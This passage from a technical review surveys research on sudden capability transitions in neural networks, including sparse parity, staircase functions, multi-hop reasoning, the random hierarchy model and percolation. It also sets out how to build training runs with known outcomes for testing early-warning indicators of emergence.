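$$R_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{R_i(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_i t}}.$$

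Setting $R_i$ to a small value $\epsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives the time at which the skill appears:

$$t_i=\frac{1}{2\eta\,p_i}\,\ln\frac{1/R_i(0)-1}{1/\epsilon-1}.$$

If all skills start at the same strength, only $p_i$ differs between them, so $t_i\propto1/p_i$. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to appear and twice as long to rise.

Suppose three skills have relative frequencies of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, which means that they make up 76, 19 and 5 percent of the data. Let each start at a strength of 0.0001, and let the commonest reach 5 percent strength at step 1,000. The formula then gives these times:

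| Relative frequency | Step at 5% strength | Step at 95% strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,940 |
| 1/4 | 4,000 | 7,760 |
| 1/16 | 16,000 | 31,000 |

Each skill is nearly complete before the next one appears. The rise takes almost as long as the wait before it, so these transitions are not very abrupt. A smaller starting strength makes them sharper. At $10^{-8}$, the rise would take about 38 percent as long as the wait.

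### How well the formula predicts real networks

The formula leaves out the time a real network needs to find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues account for this by multiplying the model's times by a constant factor of 22, which they fitted to a network trained on one skill. With this factor, the model predicted when a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would begin to learn each of five skills. The skills' frequencies therefore determine the ratios between the times, but setting the overall scale requires a trial run.

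The predicted start of each transition is more reliable than its predicted end. Networks took longer to reach full strength than the model predicted, because several neurons jointly compute a parity and some of them learn slowly.

The model also treats the skills as independent. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered models of this kind, assumes that no two skill functions are ever active on the same input. Nam and colleagues suggest that real networks come close to independence because they learn common skills so much faster than rare ones, but have not shown this.

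Evidence on the $1/p_i$ law is mixed. Nam and colleagues found the predicted relationship in a transformer trained on five skills with $\alpha=0.9$. Under the law, the fifth skill should take about 21 times as long to learn as the first. Michaud and colleagues had expected the same law, but in their 500-subtask experiment the time to learn a subtask grew as $p_i^{-0.81}$. For relative frequencies of 1, 1/4 and 1/16, that gives learning times in the ratio 1 to 3.1 to 9.4 instead of 1 to 4 to 16.

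The optimizer may explain part of the difference. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, while Nam and colleagues trained their main network with plain gradient descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied two of Adam's settings on multitask sparse parity and found that these settings could change how fast the loss fell with network size, though none matched the theory exactly. The experiments also use different loss functions and different criteria for when a subtask is learned, so an experimenter should measure the exponent for their own training setup.

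The size of a fixed training set can also be the tunable parameter. Nam and colleagues found that a network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it. The three skills, which make up 76, 19 and 5 percent of the data, would therefore need training sets of about 1,050, 4,200 and 16,800 examples respectively. With well below 800 examples of a skill, networks learned even less than the model predicts, so this transition is sharper in practice.

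### What repeated events offer a test

One run on multitask sparse parity contains several transitions, so it tests an indicator several times with the architecture, seed and optimizer held constant. Researchers can check whether an indicator gives its stated lead time for both early and late transitions.

However, adding subtasks does not always improve the test. With 500 of them, some transition is nearly always close, so an alarm at almost any step would appear correct. To avoid this, either the indicator has to show which subtask is about to change, or the transitions have to be far apart.

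Power-law frequencies put later transitions too close together, because the ratio between neighbouring frequencies shrinks towards one. With five skills, $\alpha=0.6$ and the starting strength from the worked example, the fourth skill would still be improving when the fifth appeared. Frequencies that fall by a constant factor keep the transitions separate, but with a factor of four, each skill takes four times as much training as the one before.

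Five transitions in one run are weaker evidence than five separate runs, because they share starting weights and hidden neurons. But an experimenter could give one control bit random labels, as Barak and colleagues did for whole runs, to get a negative case in the same run as the real transitions.

Newer versions of the task make some subtasks depend on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), several control bits can be on at once, and the label is then the parity of all their task bits. For example, two three-bit subtasks combine into a six-bit parity. A network might learn this six-bit parity directly, without using the three-bit ones, since a parity of parities is itself a parity. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* avoids this by joining small parities with NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the result doesn't reduce to one large parity.

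### Adding simpler terms removes the plateau

Consider two targets that depend on the same three hidden bits:

$$y=x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

The longer target is called a staircase because each term adds one bit to the previous one. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) introduced such functions in *The staircase property* and proved that a layer-by-layer training method can learn them efficiently.

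Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared these two targets. Methods that only adjust weights on features fixed in advance need at least on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either one, where $n$ is the input length. Wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to $n$, but that is not enough for them to learn the product $x_1x_2x_3$.

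For the staircase, the label times $x_1$ averages 1 over all inputs. In a batch of 32 examples, the random error in this average is about 0.25, so one batch is usually enough to identify the first bit. For the product, the label times any single bit averages zero over all inputs.

The other two bits follow because each one makes the next visible. Take a single neuron with a smooth activation function, and suppose that the network's output is still small. Keeping only the largest term in each equation, and setting all constants to one, the three relevant weights grow as follows:

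| | Product | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| $dw_1/dt$ | $w_2w_3$ | $1$ |
| $dw_2/dt$ | $w_1w_3$ | $w_1$ |
| $dw_3/dt$ | $w_1w_2$ | $w_1w_2$ |

The product column corresponds to the growth equation for single parity with $k=3$, under which weights starting at 0.01 take 90 units of time to reach 0.1.

With the staircase, $w_1$ grows at a constant rate from the start. Once the neuron responds to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ increases $w_2$, and once it responds to both inputs, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ increases $w_3$. Even if the weights start at exactly zero, they grow as $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$, so all three pass 0.1 within one unit of time. The approximation is rough by then, but its error is far smaller than the difference from 90.

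Experiments are consistent with this. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) trained a two-layer network on the three-term staircase with 50 input bits. The weights settled on the relevant bits in fewer than 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

### The size of the leap sets the length of the wait

A target can also skip steps of the staircase. Abbe and colleagues measure the largest skip with leap complexity. The leap $L$ is the largest number of new bits that any term adds to those in earlier terms, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 because every term adds one bit. The target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 2, and the product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3.

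Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with one fresh example per step, the number of training steps grows as

$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Predicted growth in steps | Effect of doubling $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $n$ | 2 times |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | $n$ | 2 times |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $n^2$ | 4 times |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $n^3$ | 8 times |

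A single parity of $k$ bits has a leap of $k$, and the predicted number of examples, $n^{k-1}$, agrees with the result of Kou and colleagues. Waiting times for leaps of 1 and 2 differ only by logarithmic factors, so a clear contrast needs a leap of at least 3.

A target with several leaps can also put several transitions into one run. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 input bits on a target whose terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the successive leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages with plateaus between them, and they describe the waits as roughly $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$ steps. Each term builds on the bits found before it, so the transitions have a fixed order, unlike those in multitask sparse parity.

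The conjecture has been proven only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and only when training is modified to fit the two layers one after the other and limit the size of the weights. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs that training alternates between plateaus and drops exist only for particular settings, such as linear networks and two-layer networks on specific data. It is not yet known whether deeper networks follow this pattern throughout training.

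### The staircase as a matched control

An experimenter can train one network on the staircase and another on the product, with the same architecture, input length and relevant bits. Both networks have to learn $x_1x_2x_3$, but only the one trained on the product takes a long time to do so. To compare them, the experimenter can multiply each network's output by $x_1x_2x_3$ and average over inputs. This average goes from about 0 to 1 in both runs.

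An alarm on the staircase is correct if the indicator is meant to predict a new capability, because the capability arrives, but false if the indicator is meant to predict a sudden jump. An indicator that behaves the same way in both runs is probably responding to the growth of the relevant weights, so its alarms are little help in predicting whether a jump is coming.

In the staircase control, the total loss falls gradually, but the strength of the three-bit term may still rise quickly. When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a staircase with four terms, it learned them one after another, with the longest last. Experimenters should therefore plot the strength of the three-bit term to see how sharply it rises before using a staircase run as a gradual control.

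The labels also differ in scale. The staircase takes the values $\pm1$ and $\pm3$, and its variance is three times that of the product, which makes the gradients larger. Dividing the staircase by $\sqrt3$ equalizes the variance but lowers the final strength of the three-bit term to about 0.58, so a fixed success criterion would have to change too.

Wide networks cannot learn some staircases from a number of examples proportional to $n$. Abbe and colleagues show this for $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, even though it meets a broader version of the one-bit-at-a-time condition. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 together leaves the target unchanged, so training treats the members of each pair identically and cannot match bit 3 to bit 1 and bit 4 to bit 2. Unequal coefficients break the symmetry. A simple chain such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ does not have this problem with any nonzero coefficients.

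That freedom could turn the control into a dial. In the target

$$y=c\,x_1+c\,x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,$$

setting $c=0$ gives the product and $c=1$ the full staircase. In the simplified growth equations, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.1 increases the time for all three weights to reach 0.1 from about 1 unit to about 5. The theorems give only the growth with $n$, so a sweep over $c$ would have to establish how the wait and the sharpness of the rise change in a real network.

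## Multi-step tasks: the number of composed steps delays and sharpens the transition

A network gets credit for each relevant bit it learns of a staircase target, but gets none for a single parity until it has all the bits. In many tasks between these two, the network can learn each part separately from the training data but is tested on a combination that needs every part. The number of parts is the task's compositional depth. If the network only has to learn the parts, the transition occurs once it has learned the slowest one, and the delay grows slowly with depth. If it also has to learn how the parts combine, each additional part can require ten times as much data.

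### Drawing unseen combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied composition with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise. Each image contained one figure, and a three-part code specified its shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training data covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in only one property.

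Concept distance is the number of properties in which two combinations differ. Three held-out combinations, such as the large blue triangle, were at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle was at distance 2. To score the images, the experimenters trained one classifier per property and multiplied the probabilities the three classifiers gave to the requested values.

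The network learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and the small blue triangle last. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch (one pass through the training data), but the figures were mostly red up to the tenth. The network began to draw the distance-1 combinations in blue around epoch 20 and the small blue triangle around epoch 40. When the experimenters added background colour as a fourth property, the order extended to distance 3. In photographs of faces, with gender, smile and hair colour as the properties, the order held only partly. The network learned one distance-1 combination before it had finished learning the training combinations.

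The amount of data per property also matters. About ten images of a large blue circle were enough for the network to learn to change colour, but it needed more images of large red triangles to learn to change shape. An experimenter who varies concept distance should therefore keep these counts fixed.

### Waiting for the last part

Okawa and colleagues explain the delay with a simple model. At every training step, the network has the same small chance of learning each of $L$ parts, independently of the others, and it never forgets a part. If the average time to learn one part is $\tau$, the probability that the network has learned it by time $t$ is about

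$$p(t)=1-e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The combination needs all $L$ parts, so the network can produce it with probability $p(t)^L$. Setting this to one half and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{1/2}=-\tau\ln\left(1-2^{-1/L}\right)\approx\tau\,(\ln L+0.37),$$

where the approximation holds for large $L$. The table gives times in units of $\tau$.

| Parts, $L$ | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success | Ratio of 90% time to 10% time |
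|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.84 | 3.65 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.34 | 3.1 |

Each doubling of the depth $L$ adds a little over half of $\tau$ to the half-success time, so the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of $L$. The rise from 10 to 90 percent success lengthens slightly, from $2.2\,\tau$ with one part to $3.0\,\tau$ with eight, so the transition becomes sharper only relative to the half-success time.

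These curves are averages over many runs. In a single run of this model, the combination becomes available as soon as the last part arrives. With eight parts, this happens at $2.7\,\tau$ on average, with a standard deviation of $1.2\,\tau$. Adding steps therefore shifts the distribution of these times, but the time in any one run remains uncertain.

The diffusion experiment supports the order the model predicts, but not its assumption that all parts are learned equally fast. For the small blue triangle, shape and size were accurate long before colour. Once two of the three accuracies are near 1, the product of all three is about equal to the third and rises no more steeply. The sudden success on this combination therefore came mainly from the late rise in colour accuracy rather than from multiplication.

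### A jump in the score or in the network

The same formula can describe a network that never changes abruptly. Suppose the network's accuracy on each step of an item is $p$, and a test counts the item as correct only if all $L$ steps are right. If errors are independent, the score is $p^L$. As the accuracy per step rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the score on five-step items rises from 8 to 33 to 77 percent.

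Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many reported jumps in language models. They asked models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on long answers seemed to jump with model size when they used all-or-nothing accuracy, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong, missing or extra tokens. Larger test sets also showed that the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the abilities that an earlier review labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

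Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models have no abrupt abilities, and later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score (a squared error on predicted probabilities). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where a jump remains.

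The survey also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. The formula divides the total improvement by a typical difference in score between neighbouring model sizes. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of 8.5, which is below the cut-off for a jump even though the last increase is 70 points.

A continuous score can also be a poor measure of the task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of 10 plus 11, where a score based on the average distance between digits gives the answers 22 and 11 the same error, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. An average can also hide a jump. In the diffusion experiment, the mean of the three classifier probabilities rose fairly smoothly while the colour of the small triangle changed late and quickly.

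Several measurements help to separate a jump in the score from a jump in the network:

- **Accuracy on each step.** If it rises smoothly and the full score stays close to its $L$th power, the score is the likely cause of the jump. If it jumps as well, the network's behaviour has changed abruptly. Real errors are seldom independent, so the power is only a rough guide.
- **Log-likelihood of the full answer.** This is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. For equally accurate steps it is $L\log p$, which multiplies any change by $L$ without turning a smooth curve into a cliff.
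- **Internal measures.** An experimenter can train a simple classifier, or probe, to read intermediate results from the network's activations. Replacing those activations with ones from another item then tests whether the network uses them.

Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This score is continuous, but a single bad step is still enough to make it poor. On an addition task, runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters under this score, so the clusters were not just an effect of exact matching. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes a similar comparison on natural-language tasks, with Pythia models trained from ten random initializations.

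Simultaneous jumps in several measures are further evidence of a real reorganisation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes this argument from continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. But measures taken from the same outputs tend to move together, so an internal measure adds more evidence. Zhao also recommends checking that a jump still appears after changing the prompt and the subset of test items.

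### What the choice of score does to an indicator's lead time

Suppose per-step accuracy follows the exponential curve with $\tau=1{,}000$ training steps, and an indicator raises its alarm at training step 600. If the event is defined as 50 percent accuracy on single-step items, it occurs at training step 693, so the lead time is 93 training steps. If the event is defined as 50 percent accuracy on eight-step items, it occurs at training step 2,489, so the same alarm in the same run has a lead time of 1,889 training steps.

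An indicator designed to detect a reorganisation inside the network has nothing to detect in such a run. Giving no warning would be correct, but a test based on the eight-step score would count it as a missed event. Per-step accuracy would be a very good indicator here. It has reached 75 percent when accuracy on eight-step items is 10 percent, and an observer could forecast the rest of the curve from it. A new indicator should be compared with this simple forecast before anyone concludes that it gives early warning.

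Multiplying accuracies is therefore a weak way to create a known transition. Other multi-step tasks work better because the number of steps changes which networks can solve the task, or how much data they need.

### Following a chain through the input

Induction, the copying ability in Howe's experiments, has a version with more than one hop. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses this example:

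$$b\;a\;e\;b\;c\;a\;b\;e\;b\;d\;e\;a$$

The last token is $a$. The previous $a$ has a $b$ after it, so the one-hop answer is $b$. For the two-hop answer, the network goes back from that $b$ to the previous $b$ and takes the token after it, which is $c$. Each further hop repeats the procedure from the new position.

A network that made one hop per layer would need about $k$ layers for $k$ hops. A transformer can do better because it processes all positions at once. After every position has found its one-hop target, each can take over the target of its target, which is two hops away. Another layer gives four hops, and the next gives eight. The paper proves that a transformer with

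$$\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$$

layers can solve the $k$-hop task, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not depend on $k$. A lower bound also grows as $\log k$, but it relies on an unproven conjecture about parallel computation and on limits to the network's width.

The experimenters trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks from 0 to 16 hops, using sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The largest solvable $k$ doubled with each layer, as the construction suggests. But the formula allows five layers to handle up to 15 hops, so a trained network can fall short of what its depth permits. The attention patterns resembled those in the proof, which suggests the networks had learned a similar method.

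In this task, an experimenter can choose a number of hops that is probably beyond a given network, and can make the task solvable by adding a layer. Runs without the added layer are useful for counting false alarms. Failure is less certain in these runs than in Howe's blocked runs, because the lower bound is asymptotic and does not prove that a particular four-layer network must fail at 16 hops.

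The number of layers needed depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence in order and keep a running summary, need at least $k$ layers unless they are wide enough. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing out intermediate results, but it needs at least $k$ additional tokens unless it is wide enough.

### Looking up stored facts

In the induction task, the input contains the whole chain. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead made networks store the links in their weights. The training text contained facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network had to answer immediately, without writing down the person in between. The training data included all the individual facts, and the test questions combined them in new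 ways.

The larger version of the task has 500 people and 20 relations. Yao and colleagues divided the people into five groups and linked each person to others in the next group up, so every chain of up to four relations has one answer. Questions start from the 100 people in the bottom group, so there are $100\cdot20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops. The smaller version has 250 people and 10 relations, so there are $50\cdot10^k$ possible questions.

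They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from random weights, with three seeds per setting, and counted a task as learned if test accuracy exceeded 80 percent. The table shows the smallest training set that met this criterion, with its share of all possible questions in brackets.

| Hops | 10 relations | 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
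| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

The two-hop figures are the smallest sets tested, so the true thresholds may be lower. From three to four hops, the number of questions needed rose by a factor of 4 with 10 relations and by a factor of 10 with 20 relations. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in $k$, although three values of $k$ can establish this only roughly.

Accuracy rose abruptly when the training data doubled. With 20 relations and four hops, it was 6.3 percent after training on one million questions and 100 percent after training on two million. With three hops, it was 4.9 percent with 100,000 training questions and 94.6 percent with 200,000. A smooth rise in the accuracy of each hop could also produce a steep curve, but in the four-hop case that accuracy would have to rise from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent when the data doubled.

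Longer questions require the network to combine more facts, and they also allow many more combinations of relations. To separate these two effects, Yao and colleagues kept four hops but allowed only one relation at each of the first two. The network then learned the task from 20,000 questions instead of two million. The number of relation combinations therefore accounts for most of the additional data that longer questions require, and the number of relations can also be tuned.

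Depth also determines how many layers the network needs. On the smaller version, with enough data for a 12-layer network, test accuracy was as follows:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Networks needed three layers to exceed 90 percent accuracy on two-hop tasks, four layers for three hops and five for four hops. Probing the 12-layer network and replacing its activations showed why each extra hop required another layer. The network identified the first person in the chain in its early layers and the later ones in successively deeper layers, rather than combining hops so that the number covered doubled with each layer.

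Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound that is proportional to $k$:

$$\text{layers}\geq\frac{k}{8\,b\,d\,H},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the network's width and $H$ the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person named in the question, and it holds only for some sets of relations. For a GPT-2 network of width 768, with 12 heads and 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore places no restriction on four-hop questions, and the evidence for one additional layer per hop is the experiment alone.

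### What moves the threshold at a fixed number of hops

Larger networks did not need fewer questions. GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters had the same thresholds on the smaller version, in one run per setting. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not help with 20 relations either.

When training began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, the network learned the four-hop task with 20 relations from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly. Yao and colleagues found that with staged training, the network developed the early lookups first and then built later ones on top of them, instead of having to develop the whole chain at once. A staircase speeds up the learning of parity in a similar way.

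More training data also makes the transition happen earlier in a run. With three hops and 20 relations, a network training on 400,000 questions reached 100 percent accuracy by step 5,000. With 200,000 questions, accuracy was 10 percent at that step and passed 90 percent by the end of training. The number of hops therefore determines when the transition happens only if the experimenter also fixes the training set.

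As with parity, putting the intermediate answers into the training text removes most of the difficulty that depth creates. Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) analyse such a case in *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*. They train a simplified one-block transformer on sequences of states, where each state is produced by applying a permutation to the previous one. An experimenter who wants depth to control the transition should leave these intermediate states out of the training data.

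### The random hierarchy model

Experimenters can find the threshold for multi-hop lookup only by running a sweep. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a task whose threshold can also be derived.

The generator starts from one of $n_c$ class labels and replaces it with a string of $s$ symbols. It then replaces each of those symbols with another string of $s$ symbols, and continues for $L$ levels in total. With $s=2$ and $L=3$, one label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. The network receives the final string as input and has to recover the label.

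At every level, each symbol has $m$ interchangeable strings, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random. The synonym lists are drawn randomly before training and then stay fixed. No string belongs to two different symbols, so every input has exactly one correct label.

For networks with more layers than the task has levels, the number of training examples needed is

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L.$$

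With eight classes and eight synonyms, this gives 512 examples for two levels, 4,096 for three and 32,768 for four. With $s=2$ and three levels there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the network needs only 0.02 percent of them.

The formula comes from a comparison of signal with noise. A learner can identify synonyms by counting how often each string appears in each class, because synonyms have the same frequencies and other strings usually do not. Let $v$ be the number of different symbols at each level. There are then $mv$ possible strings at a given place in the input, and a class can produce each in about $m^L/(mv)$ ways. Random variation in that number makes the frequencies differ by a relative amount of

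$$\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

That difference is the signal. With $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)$ of them belong to a given class and contain a given string, so the relative error in the measured frequency is

$$\left(\frac{P}{n_cmv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The signal becomes visible when the two are equal. The factor $mv$ cancels, which leaves $P=n_cm^L$.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position. The networks had one more layer than the task had levels. They varied the number of classes, symbols, synonyms and levels, and in each case test error followed an S-shaped curve as the training set grew. They defined the threshold as the training set size at which error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing, and it closely matched the formula. The number of symbols had no effect, as predicted.

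They also looked inside the networks by replacing strings in the input with synonyms and measuring how much a layer's activations changed, relative to the difference in activations between two unrelated inputs. This synonym sensitivity dropped sharply at about the same training-set size as the error, and curves from different tasks coincided when they divided the size by $P^*$. Synonym sensitivity would therefore give little advance warning of the transition, since it did not clearly fall before the threshold.

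The task also has a version in which the capability does not appear. If every string appears equally often in every class, counting strings gives no information about the class. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is a parity problem. The same kind of network stayed close to chance accuracy even when it trained on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs, and this was clearest with more than two symbols. An experimenter could therefore compare solvable and nearly unsolvable tasks with the same architecture and input length.

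The formula applies only to some networks and training settings. Two-layer fully connected networks needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, and so did deep networks under settings that prevented them from learning new internal features. With many classes, clustering the strings directly could identify synonyms from only about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ examples, so the threshold reflects how networks learn by gradient descent rather than a lack of information in the data.

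### Percolation and unseen pairs

Lubana and colleagues derived a threshold for a task in which a network must infer that two words can go together even though it has never seen them in the same sentence. They trained GPT-style transformers on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, split equally into 10 classes. A noun can take only properties from its own class. The networks also learned to unscramble sentences and to build sentences from given words.

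The experimenters draw the training data as a graph, with a line between each noun and property that occur together. If "man" and "lawyer" share the property "stoic", and "man" also goes with "walk", a path connects "lawyer" to "walk" through "stoic" and "man". A neural network could use this path to infer that lawyers walk. With few lines, the graph consists of small separate clusters and such paths are rare. As the number of lines grows, one large cluster suddenly begins to form, a transition called percolation.

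A short calculation gives the location. Let $E$ be the number of nouns, $K$ the number of properties and $q$ the probability of a line between any two. A noun is connected to about $qK$ properties, and each of those to about $qE$ nouns. Two steps through the graph therefore multiply the number of nouns reached by $q^2EK$. The cluster keeps growing if this is above 1, so the threshold is

$$q_c\simeq\frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}},$$

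or about $\sqrt{EK}$ lines in total. Each class in the standard setting has 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which puts the threshold at about 400 of 162,000 pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the number of pairs required.

In results averaged over three seeds, training went through three phases. The networks produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, they suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and shortly afterwards they improved at unscrambling and building sentences. Accuracy at matching descriptions to nouns stayed just above 10 percent until around step 10,000, then rose to between 30 and 35 percent. Memorized pairs could account for at most 20 percent, so the networks must have inferred some pairs they had not seen.

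With more descriptive properties, this last transition came later, while the sudden improvement near step 1,000 did not move. Lubana and colleagues report that the percolation model predicts how the transition shifts when the number of properties changes. However, the number of training steps needed to link a given number of pairs depends on the network and the data.

The last transition is also hard to time. In the percolation model, the largest cluster grows continuously from zero above the threshold, and the network's accuracy likewise began to rise without a jump. Because the transition is a bend in the curve, a small change in the success criterion could considerably shift when it appears to occur.

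The earlier transition might be more useful for testing indicators, because the network learned which words fit together shortly before it improved at the tasks that depend on this knowledge. The loss dropped at the same point, so the change was not limited to the all-or-nothing scores. A measure of the underlying structure could warn of improvements in several tasks at once, though only shortly beforehand.

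### How firmly depth fixes the transition

| Task | What the experimenter tunes | Predicted or measured transition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing unseen combinations | Concept distance | Wait grows roughly as $\ln L$ | Order confirmed, times not predicted |
| Chain in the input | Number of hops, $k$ | $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$ layers | Two to six layers, up to 16 hops |
| Stored facts | Number of hops, $k$ | 4 or 10 times as many questions from three to four hops | Sweep over two to four hops |
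| Random hierarchy | Levels, $L$, and synonyms, $m$ | $n_cm^L$ training examples | Derivation and sweeps over all the main settings |
| Percolation | Number of properties, $K$ | About $\sqrt{EK}$ linked pairs | Relative shift predicted |

The link between depth and the transition is best established for the random hierarchy model. Its formula gives a specific number of examples, and the derivation explains why each level multiplies that number by $m$. An experimenter can choose $m$ and $L$ before training and expect the transition near the predicted number of examples, provided the network is deep enough.

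For the chain in the input, the formula gives the exact number of layers that suffice, but this number is the same for several values of $k$, so the formula is better suited to deciding whether a network can learn the task than to moving the transition by small amounts. Stored facts produce the most abrupt change in accuracy, but their thresholds apply only to the numbers of people and relations tested. Changing the order of the training data also moved the four-hop threshold by a factor of 20.

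The tunable parameter in the percolation task is the number of properties. Longer paths matter only because they help connect the graph. The drawing task fixes little more than the order in which combinations appear.

None of these formulas predicts the training step at which the capability appears. The thresholds for layers and training examples, like the task-diversity threshold, involve settings that vary between runs, and the drawing and percolation models need a measured time scale. To test an indicator's lead time, an experimenter would have to choose a setting above the threshold, fix the training set and learning rate, and measure when the capability appears in each run.

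## Turning a parameter setting into training runs with known answers

An experimenter can measure event times in a set of calibration runs and use them to predict the outcomes of new runs at the same settings. An indicator computed from only the early part of those new runs has to match the known outcomes and add information that the prediction lacks.

### The procedure

1. Choose a task, some settings at which the capability should appear, and some at which it cannot.
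2. Fix an absolute success criterion before training.
3. Train calibration runs with different seeds at each setting, changing only the tunable parameter between settings, and record the event times.
4. Predict the outcome of new runs, either as a range of event times or as no event.
5. Train the new runs and feed each log to the indicator one evaluation at a time, up to the event.

The criterion should lie where performance rises steeply, so that a slightly different choice would give nearly the same event time. For parity, Barak and colleagues required 100 percent accuracy on 8,192 new examples, which guessing cannot reach. For regression, the criterion could be an error on new tasks within 10 percent of ridge regression's error, which the experimenter can compute without any training.

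The range in step 4 can simply run from the earliest to the latest event time in the calibration runs. If there are 20 of these runs and they differ only in seed, the event time of another such run will fall in that range with probability 19/21, or about 90 percent.

The length of a log must not reveal the answer. If every log stopped halfway to its event, an indicator could forecast the event time perfectly by doubling the number of entries. Feeding in one evaluation at a time avoids this, because the indicator has to raise its alarm before it has the log's full length.

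### One setting can give both successes and failures

Near a transition, runs with the same setting may have different outcomes. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest networks all failed. Once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, their scores split into a low and a high cluster. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with size and exceeded half only in considerably larger networks.

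The amount of relevant training data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10 percent, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20 percent, every copy scored about as well as guessing or better.

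At such settings, an experimenter can predict only the probability of success. Even 20 successes in 20 calibration runs are consistent with a true success rate of 86 percent. Settings far from the split give more reliable labels, but those near it are useful for testing indicators because they produce both successes and failures with identical parameters. An indicator therefore cannot distinguish these runs by their parameters alone.

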